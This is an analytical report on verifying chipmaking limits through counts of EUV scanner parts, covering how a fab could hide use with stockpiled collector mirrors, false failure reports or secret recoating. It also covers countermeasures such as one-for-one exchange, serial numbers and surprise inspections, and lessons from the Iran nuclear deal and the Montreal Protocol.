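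Bloomberg described ASML as trying to prove a negative, and said it was unclear what information would satisfy the Americans. Checking that every scanner ASML has made is outside China would be much easier than searching the whole country for one, which no one can do. ASML says it knows the exact location of all 340, and inspectors could visit them because a few companies own most of them. The total is consistent with ASML's published shipments.

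The 26 retired scanners would need the most attention. A retired machine uses no parts and presumably sends no data, so neither maintenance needs nor ASML's network would show that it had moved. Inspectors would have to see each machine or proof of its destruction. Even a complete count of scanners would not show whether components had reached China or whether China had built its own scanner.

Nobody had announced such an inspection by early July. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, said any investigation would be a matter for Dutch customs, and told The Economist on 2 July that his government was not investigating the claim. The American officials would not say why Washington had taken no tougher action if they had evidence of a scanner in China. People briefed on the claim described it to The Economist as "unverified" yet "not unfounded".

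## How stockpiling defeats the count

Delivery records show what a fab bought, but a fab can buy a mirror years before using it. Even if ASML, the coating firms and customs recorded every delivery perfectly, a monitor relying on those records would miss any mirrors a chipmaker had stockpiled before the records began. The chipmaker can then run its scanners more than it declares, ordering only the parts its declared passes would need and drawing the rest from its stockpile.

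The deception lasts until the store is empty:

concealment time = hidden stock × passes per part ÷ hidden passes per year

In the reference fleet, the chipmaker hides 6 million passes a year, enough to wear out six collectors that each last 1 million passes. If it stored 12 collectors before the baseline (the verified count of parts on hand when monitoring begins), it can hide the extra passes for 12 ÷ 6 = 2 years.

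A stock of 12 collectors can cover 12 million hidden passes, enough for 600,000 wafers with 20 EUV layers each, and the chipmaker decides how quickly to make them. If it ran all 20 scanners at full capacity, it could hide 8 million passes a year for 18 months. If it hid only 1.2 million a year, a tenth of its declared figure, the stock would last ten years, so small-scale cheating is the easiest to cover this way.

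A yearly stock balance would count parts the fab drew from its declared spares but miss any that the chipmaker never declared.

### Which supplies keep

The table gives the stock of each supply that would cover two years of the reference fleet's hidden passes, using the lifetimes and amounts per pass assumed earlier.

| Supply | Stock for 12 million hidden passes | How long it keeps |
|---|---|---|
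| Collectors | 12 | Probably years |
| Pellicles | 2,400 | Unclear, and they break easily |
| Photoresist | 6,000 litres | Months |
| Droplet generators | None if the tin stream never stops, 150 if it stops whenever a scanner is idle | Probably years, if sealed from air |
| Hydrogen | None if the gas stays on, about 340 tonnes if it stops whenever a scanner is idle | Hard to store in such amounts |

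Collector mirrors are the easiest to stockpile. Tin and ions from the light source do nearly all the damage to them, so a mirror in a clean, sealed crate should hardly age. Twelve weigh about half a tonne and would fit in a van. The main risk is that they go out of date. ASML's newer collector module reflects more light, and if a fab upgraded its scanners, its stored mirrors might slow them down or no longer fit.

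Stockpiling 2,400 pellicles would cost about $100 million at the price TrendForce reported. Nobody appears to have published how long a pellicle membrane lasts in storage. Resist spoils, so even a fab that rotates its stock can hide excess resist for only a year or two.

### Stockpiling under export controls

Chipmakers stock up when they expect to lose their suppliers. Samsung did it with photoresist in 2019, and Chinese companies have done it repeatedly since the United States, the Netherlands and Japan began to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

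The Chinese foundry SMIC's orders in 2020 included more than a year's worth of consumable parts, according to industry sources cited in KrASIA's *China's SMIC stockpiles chip equipment to counter US restrictions*. SMIC was also working with other Chinese chipmakers on a shared reserve and had a central warehouse for it. It raised its planned capital spending that year from $3.1 billion to $6.7 billion, although one of its chief executives had denied that it was buying more because of a possible American clampdown.

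A year's supply of parts can hide much more than a year of cheating, because only the excess use comes out of the store. If the reference fleet stored a year's supply of collectors at its true rate of use, it would have 18, enough to cover the excess for three years. If companies share a warehouse, parts can move between a fab and the common reserve, so inspectors would have to balance the stock for the whole group of companies, not just one fab.

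In early 2023, Che's *Tech war* quoted a source who said a large Beijing equipment firm had "filled several large warehouses" with materials and components, some of which were not under export control. Another source, who bought Japanese products for Chinese customers, said some companies were ordering more than their production plans required. Che noted there was little hard data to show stockpiling.

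The hard data published since then mostly cover whole machines. Taipei Times (2024) reported that China's imports of lithography equipment from the Netherlands reached $1.1 billion in December 2023, the month before new Dutch restrictions began. That was almost 1,000 percent more than a year earlier, but the comparison probably exaggerates the rush because the starting point was low. By Che's figures, China's imports of all chipmaking equipment had fallen 35 percent in December 2022.

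Annual figures are more convincing evidence of stockpiling. For a 2025 investigation, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party obtained sales data from ASML and four other equipment makers. China's share of ASML's sales of immersion scanners, the most advanced DUV type, rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. When Dutch controls cut off the best models, Chinese orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled in a year. *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, put China's purchases of these scanners at 90 in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

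Staggered export controls made stockpiling easier. The United States tightened its controls in October 2022, but the Dutch did not extend theirs to the relevant DUV tools until September 2024. A 2026 report by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the gap as a two-year window in which Chinese firms could stockpile.

McGuire also calls these purchases stockpiling, but he expects the scanners to form the core of China's AI chip production, which means using them rather than storing them. If the buyers had mainly been filling warehouses, spending should have dropped once the warehouses were full, but China spent $49.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, only 0.5 percent less than in 2024, according to the trade association SEMI. Buyers may still have feared further restrictions, but much of the equipment was probably for new factories. The figures are good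 evidence that chipmakers buy early when they see controls coming, but weak evidence of how many parts anyone has in store.

### Why an honest fab keeps spares

Fabs need regular imports of everything from spare parts to chemicals (Fortune, 2025), and a scanner that waits a day for a part can lose more than 3,000 passes. An honest chipmaker therefore keeps some spares, and the number depends on how long an interruption it wants to be able to keep running through.

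Suppose the reference fleet made only its declared 12 million passes and used 12 collectors a year, with failures at random. The table shows how many spares it would need for a 99 percent chance of not running out before supplies resumed. The last column shows how long those spares would cover the 6 million hidden passes if a monitor looked only at deliveries.

| Interruption the fab wants to survive | Spare collectors | Hidden passes covered for |
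|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 | 2 months |
| Two months | 6 | 1 year |
| Six months | 12 | 2 years |

A chipmaker worried about a six-month trade dispute would thus want the same stock that would hide two years of cheating. Collectors wear more predictably than this assumes, so a careful fab could manage with fewer, but a stock of 12 would be hard to call unreasonable after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019 and the United States restricted exports to SMIC in 2020.

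Even people who follow the industry may not know why a company made a purchase. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC Stockpiles Raw Materials Ahead of Possible U.S. Sanctions* gives two explanations for SMIC's heavy buying in 2023. The company may have feared new American restrictions, or it may have expected more orders from Huawei, which hoped to ship as many as 20 million of its Mate 60 phones that year.

Some spare parts are stored outside the fab. ASML's *Customer support* says that the company meets more than 99 percent of requests for parts within 24 hours and stores spares close to its customers' machines. A chipmaker that trusts ASML to keep delivering therefore has less reason to hold dozens of mirrors itself. Inspectors would also have to count the parts in ASML's local warehouses, because otherwise a fab could borrow from one just before a count.

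### Buying before the baseline

A chipmaker that starts early can build a hidden stockpile with a fairly small increase in orders. Suppose the reference fleet already runs at 90 percent utilization and uses 18 collectors a year while governments negotiate. If the talks last two years, ordering 24 a year leaves 12 in stock by the end. ASML could easily mistake the one-third increase in orders for ordinary growth.

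Short notice would make stockpiling harder. The MATCH Act, the US bill to restrict equipment sales and servicing in China, would give allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. To store 12 collectors in that time, the chipmaker would have to order about 19 instead of its usual seven. ASML would notice, and might not be able to supply them. But lawmakers introduced the bill in April 2026 and it was still a proposal in October, so anyone who took it seriously had months of warning before the 150 days could begin. A treaty on advanced chips would probably take longer.

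Inspectors can counter stockpiling by checking the baseline against the makers' records instead of relying on the stock the chipmaker shows them. ASML's annual report, which the House committee quotes, names the German company Carl Zeiss SMT as its only supplier of collectors, so one firm's production records should cover every new one. If the reference chipmaker had received 150 collectors since it bought its first scanner and had returned or scrapped 120, inspectors should find 30, with 20 in scanners and 10 in storage.

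The weak point is the figure of 120 scrapped mirrors, because a chipmaker that wanted to hide 12 mirrors could claim to have scrapped them years ago, before anyone asked for proof. Honest mistakes also matter because the hidden excess is small. A 4 percent error in the 150 deliveries is six mirrors, which equals the excess from a full year of cheating.

Inspectors would also have to measure the collector mirrors inside the scanners. In an ordinary month the 20 installed collectors are on average about half worn, so together they have about 10 million passes left. If the chipmaker put new collectors in every scanner just before the baseline, the installed set would have 20 million. Inspectors who counted only the spares would miss the extra 10 million passes, enough to cover the hidden output for 20 months. The chipmaker could also keep the half-worn collectors it had taken out.

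### Reporting failures that did not happen

A chipmaker that did not stock up in time could ask for extra mirrors by reporting that some had failed early. The monitor would see 18 deliveries instead of 12, but the chipmaker would have given a reason for each extra one, such as a drop of tin falling onto the mirror from the vessel wall.

*One-for-one exchange* makes stockpiling harder. A fab that receives a new mirror only when it hands over the old one cannot increase the number it holds. American export law already contains such a rule. The eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* lets a company send replacement parts abroad without a separate licence if each one replaces a part in equipment it lawfully exported. It requires the old part to be destroyed or promptly returned to the supplier. It does not allow exports of parts to hold as spares, except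 to replace spares that the original export authorised, so the stock stays constant.

The rule has gaps that a treaty would need to close. It lets the owner destroy the old part abroad, and for most goods the exporter does not have to keep a certificate of destruction. It also excludes operating supplies, which probably include tin and resist, and a fab has no used resist to return anyway. Parts that improve a machine's performance do not count as replacements, so the rule would probably exclude ASML's more reflective collector. An exchange scheme would therefore need its own list of which new part may replace which old one.

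Inspectors could check the reported cause by examining the returned mirror. A drop of tin should leave a dark patch, while ordinary wear dims the mirror more widely. A mirror in good condition would show that the report was false. The chipmaker's best reply would be that its mirrors wear faster than other chipmakers', and the spread among Fomenkov's three scanners is wide enough to make that plausible. Exchanging old mirrors for new ones stops a stock from growing, but an inspector can't tell from a worn mirror how many wafers it exposed.

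Exchange could also fail if a fab returned its mirrors half worn and always received new ones. It would have as many mirrors as before, but with more life left in them. Inspectors would have to record the wear on each returned mirror as well as its serial number.

### Taking parts from idle and retired scanners

A scanner that no longer runs still contains a collector, a droplet generator and other useful parts. The people who most need spare parts already take them from old machines. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that the engineers behind China's EUV prototype dismantled older ASML components and used parts from second-hand ASML, Nikon and Canon tools, often bought at Chinese auctions. Russian importers obtained spare parts for ASML machines at least 170 times between February 2022 and December 2023, according to customs data from the Dutch newspaper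 Trouw, summarised in The Moscow Times' *Russian Firms Bought Dutch Microchip-Making Machine Parts via China* (2024).

Both examples involve a much larger second-hand market than EUV has. The Russian parts were for machines built from the late 1990s to the early 2000s, which have passed through many owners. ASML counts only 26 retired EUV scanners.

Salvaging collectors from idle scanners wouldn't hide many extra passes. A half-worn collector gives the reference fleet half a million passes, or one month of cheating. Even if one chipmaker got all 26 retired machines, each with a half-worn collector, they would cover a little over two years. Many of the retired machines are probably early models whose collectors may not fit a newer vessel.

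An inspector could seal the vessel door of an idle scanner, or require the owner to return the collector when it retires the machine. A seal would need regular checks, and a chipmaker could object that it delays a restart. Few collectors could be stockpiled this way, so recording their serial numbers might be enough.

### Later swaps and outside repairs

A fab can stretch its mirror supply without buying more by waiting longer to change each one. The earlier calculation of swap thresholds showed that this can hide extra passes indefinitely if honest fabs change their mirrors early. Even a small delay makes a hidden store last longer. If the reference fleet got 10 percent more passes from every mirror, its 12 declared deliveries a year would cover 13.2 million of the 18 million passes, and the 12 hidden mirrors would cover the rest for two years and nine months instead of two years.

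Repairs outside the monitored chain can make the hidden stock last much longer. Suppose a coating firm that doesn't report to the monitor restores hidden mirrors to new condition:

concealment time with repair = concealment time ÷ (1 − share of worn mirrors saved)

If the firm successfully repairs half of the worn mirrors each time, each mirror is used twice on average and the stock of 12 lasts four years. If it repairs 90 percent, the rate ASML reports for returned parts of all kinds, the stock lasts 20 years. A repair that restored only the top of the coating would add less time, but a chipmaker with a secret repairer could still keep cheating with a stock that fits in one room.

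One-for-one exchange would stop a fab from repairing and reusing registered mirrors, because it would have to hand over each worn one. It would not affect mirrors that were never registered, so the monitor would have to find whoever repairs those. Few firms can recoat a collector, and inspectors could visit the known ones, but a government that supported the cheating might set up its own facility. According to TechSpot, China's engineers still find it very hard to match the precision of Western optics, though cleaning a mirror is probably easier than recoating one.

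Parts from outside suppliers can also change a scanner's performance. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese fabs use reverse engineering and grey-market components to make their immersion scanners faster and more accurate. If a chipmaker did this to an EUV scanner, ASML's figures for its maximum output, and perhaps for how many passes its parts last, would be wrong.

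### Serial numbers and surprise visits

If Zeiss and the repair firms register every mirror's serial number, an inspector who opens a scanner and finds an unregistered number has found a violation, regardless of that year's mirror count.

In the reference fleet, a third of the mirrors in use would come from the hidden store. An inspector who opened one scanner at random would therefore have about a one in three chance of finding a hidden-store mirror, and opening three would raise the chance to about 70 percent. At 8 hours a scanner, the fab would lose roughly 3,300 passes from three openings, a tiny fraction of its yearly output. The fab would lose no time if the inspector waited for a scheduled swap, but the chipmaker would then know which mirror the inspector would see.

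Inspections would have to be unannounced, because even a day's notice would give a fab with enough engineers time to replace its seven or so unregistered mirrors, which could take a single 8-hour shift. The fab could also copy a registered number onto a hidden mirror. To catch this, inspectors would need to read every number on the same day, or compare the mirror with a stored map of its reflectivity, a pattern much harder to fake than a number.

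Unannounced visits depend on the host government. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that American export officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to inspect sites there. An agreement would have to grant access in advance. It would also have to cover warehouses away from the fab, because a chipmaker has no reason to keep a secret store beside its scanners. Inspectors are unlikely to find mirrors kept in an ordinary building in another city unless someone tells them where to look. Checking the scanners would work better, because a hidden mirror eventually has to be installed in one.

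### Ceilings and sealed stores

A ceiling on spares limits how much a fab could do with its declared stock between inspections. The hidden passes it allows are at most

ceiling × passes per part

A ceiling of six spare collector mirrors allows up to 6 million passes, or 300,000 wafers, before the spares run out, and a ceiling of two allows 2 million passes, or 100,000 wafers. The next count would show that the spares were gone, but the chipmaker would already have the chips. A ceiling also doesn't limit undeclared mirrors or the life left in the installed ones.

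The United States has tried a related limit on deliveries. Samsung and SK Hynix used to have open-ended permission to ship American equipment to their fabs in China. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Annual Site License on Exports to Samsung, SK hynix* (2025) reported that American officials proposed a yearly "site license" instead in September 2025. It would specify the quantities of equipment, parts and materials in advance, and anything beyond them would need separate approval. Washington granted both companies annual licences for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*.

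South Korean officials and executives objected that nobody can predict breakdowns a year ahead. American officials replied that they could issue urgent licences quickly, but people in the industry doubted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. government considers annual permits for Samsung and SK hynix*. Any fixed quota encourages a fab to ask for too many parts, because running out halfway through the year costs far more than having some left over. In the reference fleet, a quota of 15 collectors instead of 12 would add three a year to the stock, half of what the chipmaker needs for its hidden passes. Urgent approvals would also let the chipmaker obtain parts by falsely reporting a failure.

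A better rule would limit the fab's stock of spares and let deliveries replace only the parts it returns. Inspectors could keep the spares in a sealed room, or the chipmaker could leave them in ASML's local warehouse and hold almost none. If each of the reference fleet's 12 declared swaps meant a day's wait for a mirror, the fab would lose at most 39,000 passes a year, or 0.3 percent of its declared output. It would usually lose less, because engineers can watch a collector dim for months and order its replacement in time.

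ASML would then hold the sealed store, which again requires trusting the company. Inspectors could put their own seal on the store and ask ASML to report each opening. Chipmakers would probably accept this more readily for collectors than for droplet generators, because a busy fleet needs a new droplet generator almost every day, sometimes without warning.

### Withholding parts to stop a scanner

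Governments could also use the supply of parts to enforce an agreement. If a chipmaker broke its limits or expelled inspectors, suppliers would stop sending parts, and its scanners would eventually fail. Supporters of tighter controls on China propose this for DUV machines. The American Enterprise Institute report says China's immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site, and recommends cutting off that maintenance. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep operating its DUV scanners without ASML's help.

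Nobody has yet tested this properly. The United States barred Americans from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese fabs, and American companies stopped visits and remote support. McGuire says the fabs still operated and expanded because companies in allied countries continued to supply and maintain their tools. Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt* reports that in 2024 ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, said the company could service a limited number of restricted machines in China, but without American parts. Later that year Evertiq, an electronics news site, reported that the Dutch government was likely to limit repairs and spare parts, and that the affected machines would become inoperable from 2025 once support ended. In November 2025 McGuire described allied companies' staff as still present at SMIC and Huawei facilities, so support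 had not ended.

The MATCH Act would test the effect of stockpiling, because its limits on servicing and spare parts would cover every fab of SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese companies. Chinese fabs have had since at least 2020 to prepare.

If supplies were cut off, EUV scanners should stop much sooner than DUV scanners, because a droplet generator lasts only about a month. Suppose the reference fleet, running at 90 percent, is cut off from all supplies while it has 12 spare collectors and 20 spare droplet generators, and the parts in its scanners are on average half worn. The collectors would last 15 months, but the generators would last only about six weeks if the tin stream never stopped, and the fleet would stop when they ran out.

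The chipmaker could stretch those six weeks to almost six months by running only five of its scanners. It would still make only about 2 million passes in total, but it could reserve all of them for its most important chips, which would be enough for about 100,000 wafers.

The chipmaker would need almost 300 spare generators to use up its collectors before it ran out of generators. A store that large would be much easier to notice than 12 mirrors. The reference fleet uses about 250 generators a year at any level of utilization, so an order for twice that number would have few innocent explanations. Counting generators could therefore warn a monitor that a chipmaker was preparing for a cut-off. The warning would fail if generators lasted longer than the monitor thought. If they lasted 1,000 hours instead of 700, the fleet would use 175 a year, and a chipmaker that kept ordering 250 could store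 300 in four years without placing an unusual order.

A stockpile can hide extra use for longer than it can keep the fleet running without deliveries. The 12 spare collectors would cover two years of hidden passes, because ordinary deliveries supply the rest of the fleet's use, but only eight months of the fleet's full consumption if deliveries stopped. A cheating chipmaker would lose the ability to hide its extra use as soon as that happened.

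Threatening to withhold parts also gives honest chipmakers a reason to hoard them, as SMIC did in 2020, and every extra spare makes a parts count less reliable. An agreement could guarantee supplies to any fab that passed its last inspection, in return for a low limit on spares. Chipmakers might not believe the guarantee, however. The United States gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC an indefinite waiver for shipments to their fabs in China, on condition that they met security requirements and disclosed certain information, then ended it on 31 December 2025.

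## How other treaties have counted spares and stocks

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, inspectors counted and numbered the main parts of every declared uranium centrifuge. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report how much of each ozone-depleting chemical they make, import and export, but the calculation of their consumption leaves out stockpiles.

### Replacing centrifuges in Iran

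A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, which separates the lighter atoms needed for reactor fuel and bombs from the heavier ones. The gas spins inside a rotor of thin-walled tubes, which some models join with flexible sections called bellows. Centrifuges sometimes crash, so a plant needs spares, but a country could also use those spares to equip a secret plant.

*Nuclear-related commitments*, the first annex to the Iran nuclear deal as published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), barred Iran from running more than 5,060 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, for ten years. Iran had to move the surplus machines into a separate hall there, under continuous IAEA monitoring. The hall held about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

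Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, inspectors had to confirm that an IR-1 centrifuge had failed before Iran removed it. Iran could then replace it with one IR-1 from storage, but not with a faster model. The same check would help catch a chipmaker that falsely reported broken mirrors.

Iran could not make new IR-1s until its stock of spares fell to 500. After that, it could make them only as fast as they failed and could never hold more than 500 spares. The stock would have fallen that far within ten years only if about 950 machines, or 19 percent of those running, failed each year. At any lower failure rate, a new IR-1 made while the limit lasted would have been a violation in itself.

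Iran also had to declare its stock of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows and report every change. The IAEA could count and number them all, including those inside finished centrifuges. Iran had to declare the machines that made these parts, such as those that press metal or wind fibre into thin tubes, and let inspectors monitor them. These rules were to last 20 years, twice as long as the limit on running centrifuges.

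To monitor Iran this closely, inspectors had daily access to the Natanz enrichment buildings and could use electronic seals that reported their own status. In 2025 the IAEA put the cost of monitoring Iran's commitments and carrying out the wider inspections under its Additional Protocol at €10.4 million a year.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could hold only 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. IAEA inspectors measured the uranium directly rather than estimating production from the number of failed centrifuges. They counted centrifuge parts to make sure that Iran was not building machines to use elsewhere. The closest equivalent for scanners would be counting droplet generators to look for a hidden scanner.

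### How the inspectors lost count

The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to drop its commitments step by step. On 23 February 2021 it stopped applying them altogether, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges. In June 2022 Iran had the IAEA's cameras and other monitoring equipment removed.

By 2024 the IAEA could no longer check how many rotor tubes, bellows and complete rotors Iran was making, or whether they were going into permitted centrifuges. In *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and would not be able to restore it. Continuity of knowledge means an unbroken record of an item since inspectors last verified it.

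Inspectors could enter Iran's enrichment plants until June 2025, so they knew how many centrifuges were installed there. On their last visits to the three plants, between 27 May and 11 June, they found 125 full-sized cascades, or linked groups, with more than 20,000 centrifuges in total. But they had last checked centrifuge manufacturing in February 2021, so they knew only that Iran had built at least that many, and it could have had any number more in storage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) lists centrifuges built before the war but never installed among the things inspectors still need to verify.

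Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Satellite images showed damage to buildings in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan where Iran had made centrifuges or their parts. Inspectors may never learn how many unrecorded rotors, if any, those buildings held.

The agency could still estimate that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began, because it had been verifying activity until the day before and knew how the plants normally ran. It had no such basis for estimating the centrifuge stock, since no one from the agency had seen the workshops for more than four years.

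In 2026 the agency knew even less. In its 4 June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA said it could not provide any information on Iran's current centrifuge inventory or on whether Iran had stopped making centrifuges. The agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. By November, inspectors had been able to visit only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

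Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). Without a count of uninstalled centrifuges, nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how many the plant could have received.

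### The Montreal Protocol's definition of consumption

The Montreal Protocol limits and phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including many old refrigerants. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, publishes the definition that parties (the countries that have joined) use to calculate their consumption:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Production here excludes recycled chemicals and any the country has destroyed by approved methods or used up as *feedstock*, the raw material for other chemicals.

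The Montreal Protocol's consumption figure measures new supply, not use. If a country imports 100 tonnes of a refrigerant and stores it all, its consumption that year is 100 tonnes. If it uses that stock the next year and imports no more, its consumption is zero. Calculating actual use would require a full stock balance and an allowance for recycling. A monitor who saw only deliveries to a fab would also need a stock balance to work out how many parts the fab had used.

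The definition suits a phase-out quite well because the parties want countries to stop making the chemicals, and once new production and trade end, the remaining stocks can only shrink. It matters less whether somebody uses a tonne this year or in three years. But under an agreement that caps chip production every year, the parties would need to know in which year a scanner ran.

### Chemicals made in one year and stored for another

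Stockpiles still cause difficulties for the Protocol's annual limits. If a factory unintentionally makes 10 tonnes of a banned chemical as a by-product in December and destroys them in January, they count as production in the first year. The deduction for destroying them comes in the second, so the country exceeds its limit of zero in the first year although nobody used the chemical.

By 2006 several parties had said they exceeded their limits because they were stockpiling. Some said they were storing the excess to destroy it later, and others to use it as feedstock or export it to developing countries that still needed it. Some had imported feedstock early, which the treaty's compliance committee already considered within the rules. In *Decision XVIII/17*, the parties asked the Ozone Secretariat to keep a record of the other cases, "for information purposes only", and agreed to revisit the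 question three years later.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol settled how to treat stockpiled excesses of ozone-depleting substances in 2010. By then the secretariat had recorded 29 cases since 1999, involving 12 parties. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/20* requires a party to identify any excess it has stockpiled for one of the accepted purposes. The committee takes no further action if the party reports that it has measures in place to prevent any other use. The decision does not provide for inspections of the stockpile.

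Few parties have relied on the rule lately. The Ozone Secretariat listed six cases from five parties for 2023 and five from four parties for 2024. The amounts can be tiny. According to the Secretariat, Spain reported 0.8 tonnes of methyl chloroform, weighted by its damage to the ozone layer, as a by-product awaiting destruction.

The arrangement seems reasonable when a country has little to gain by lying about a by-product, but it would be a poor model for scanner parts. A chipmaker could say its extra collectors were for a fab it planned to open in two years, and a monitor who accepted declared purposes would have no reason to look at them again.

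The parties to the Montreal Protocol have asked for more information about stocks of methyl bromide, a fumigant used on crops and soil. Countries that want an exemption to keep using it must report how much they hold, and the Ozone Secretariat recorded that the treaty's expert committee presented the amounts "on hand" at the end of 2016. Two such figures, together with a country's consumption between those dates (production plus imports minus exports), give a rough estimate of how much it used. But the countries supply the figures themselves, and only those seeking exemptions have to do so.

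An auditor who weighed every cylinder in a declared store would have a firmer figure for that day, but could not tell from the weight when the gas was made or whether there was more in another building. One tonne of methyl bromide looks the same as another, whereas a collector can carry a serial number.

Supply figures can also be inconsistent when no stockpile is involved. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, examined data on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a class of refrigerants, from 147 developing countries in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). Production had exceeded consumption every year since 2014, by a total of 19,976 tonnes weighted for ozone damage, more than one and a half times the countries' latest annual consumption.

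If the data follow the treaty's definition, HCFCs in domestic storage already count as consumed, so they should not contribute to the gap. The gap could come from exports to richer countries, or from shipments that the exporting country recorded and the importing country did not. A monitor comparing ASML's shipments with chipmakers' receipts might find similar gaps and would have to trace individual parts to explain them.

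### What the two cases imply for scanner parts

Iran's experience shows why the first count would matter most. The count of rotors and bellows started from a list that Iran supplied. Inspectors could number every rotor they saw, but a rotor that Iran had hidden beforehand would have been missing from every later balance, because each count built on the first, however careful the monitoring.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker found that an early inspection system focused on declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system, and Baker knew of no major failure by the strongest version, which lets inspectors investigate suspicious sites, often with tips from national intelligence agencies. A collector baseline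 would probably need similar powers, because a list of declared mirrors would not help inspectors find a warehouse of undeclared ones.

The Montreal Protocol does not count chemicals inside manufactured products, such as the refrigerant in a finished refrigerator. If a scanner agreement copied that exclusion, it would not count the ten collectors installed in ten new scanners, which are enough for about 10 million passes.

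A break in monitoring leaves a permanent gap in the records. Iran's cameras and seals could have been back in place within weeks of a new agreement, but inspectors would still have lacked records of production for the years they missed. If a chipmaker shut inspectors out for a year, they would have to take a new baseline when they returned, without knowing what had arrived in the meantime. The IAEA's estimate of Iran's uranium suggests that short breaks are less harmful, provided that inspectors know how the plant was running just before they lost access.

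The Montreal Protocol's definition of consumption also shows how a monitor that uses supply as a measure of use can miss use drawn from stocks. The next table illustrates this with the invented chipmaker that has 20 scanners. The chipmaker hides 12 collectors before monitoring begins and then runs at 90 percent utilization. It orders only 12 collectors a year until the hidden ones are gone, and 18 a year after that.

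| Period since monitoring began | Collectors delivered | Collectors used | Share of use missing from deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 | 18 | 33 percent |
| 2 years | 24 | 36 | 33 percent |
| 5 years | 78 | 90 | 13 percent |
| 10 years | 168 | 180 | 7 percent |

Deliveries are a bad measure of use after two years but a fair one after ten, because the hidden stock stays the same size while total use grows. Over ten years, however, ASML would probably have changed the mirrors several times, which would also have changed the number of passes per collector.

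A long average also cannot prove that the chipmaker was honest. If the chipmaker went back to 60 percent as soon as the hidden collectors ran out, it would receive 120 collectors over the ten years, as many as its declared passes required. Most statisticians would call that a good estimate of its true use of 132, but the 9 percent difference would correspond to the 12 million undeclared passes.

### Where the comparisons fail

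Iran made its own centrifuges, so when it shut the inspectors out, nobody else had a full record of what it had produced. Zeiss makes every new collector and ASML distributes them, so a monitor might be able to reconstruct a fab's deliveries from the suppliers' records after a gap in monitoring. But if ASML stopped cooperating, or the Dutch government left the agreement, the monitor would lose its best records for every fab at once.

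A bigger difference is that worn mirrors can go back into service after recoating, so their number need not fall. Iran's stock of spare IR-1s could only go down until it reached 500, because each failed machine left the plant and another came out of storage. The Montreal Protocol can exclude recycled chemicals from its count of production because the parties mainly want to stop new ones from being made, but an agreement on scanners would have to count recoated mirrors too.

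Inspectors can also confirm more easily that a centrifuge has failed than that a mirror has worn out. A crashed centrifuge no longer spins, but an inspector who confirmed that a mirror had lost 20 percent of its reflectivity still could not tell whether an honest fab would have replaced it yet.

The Iran nuclear deal's procedure for visiting undeclared sites would be much too slow for mirrors. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access, the other parties had 7 more to advise on a solution, and Iran had another 3 to carry it out. Moving a hidden enrichment plant in 24 days is difficult, and traces of uranium may remain, but a chipmaker could move 12 stored mirrors by van in an afternoon.

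The Montreal Protocol also has evidence that does not depend on anyone's accounts, because ozone-damaging chemicals escape into the air, where scientists can measure them. In November 2025 the parties agreed to improve regional monitoring (Ozone Secretariat, *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, 2025). Such measurements can reveal a release that no country has reported, but they also pick up leaks from old equipment and would miss a well-sealed store. A scanner releases nothing that would let a distant observer count its passes. The closest equivalent is the chips it helps make, which a monitor could look for in data centres and on the market.
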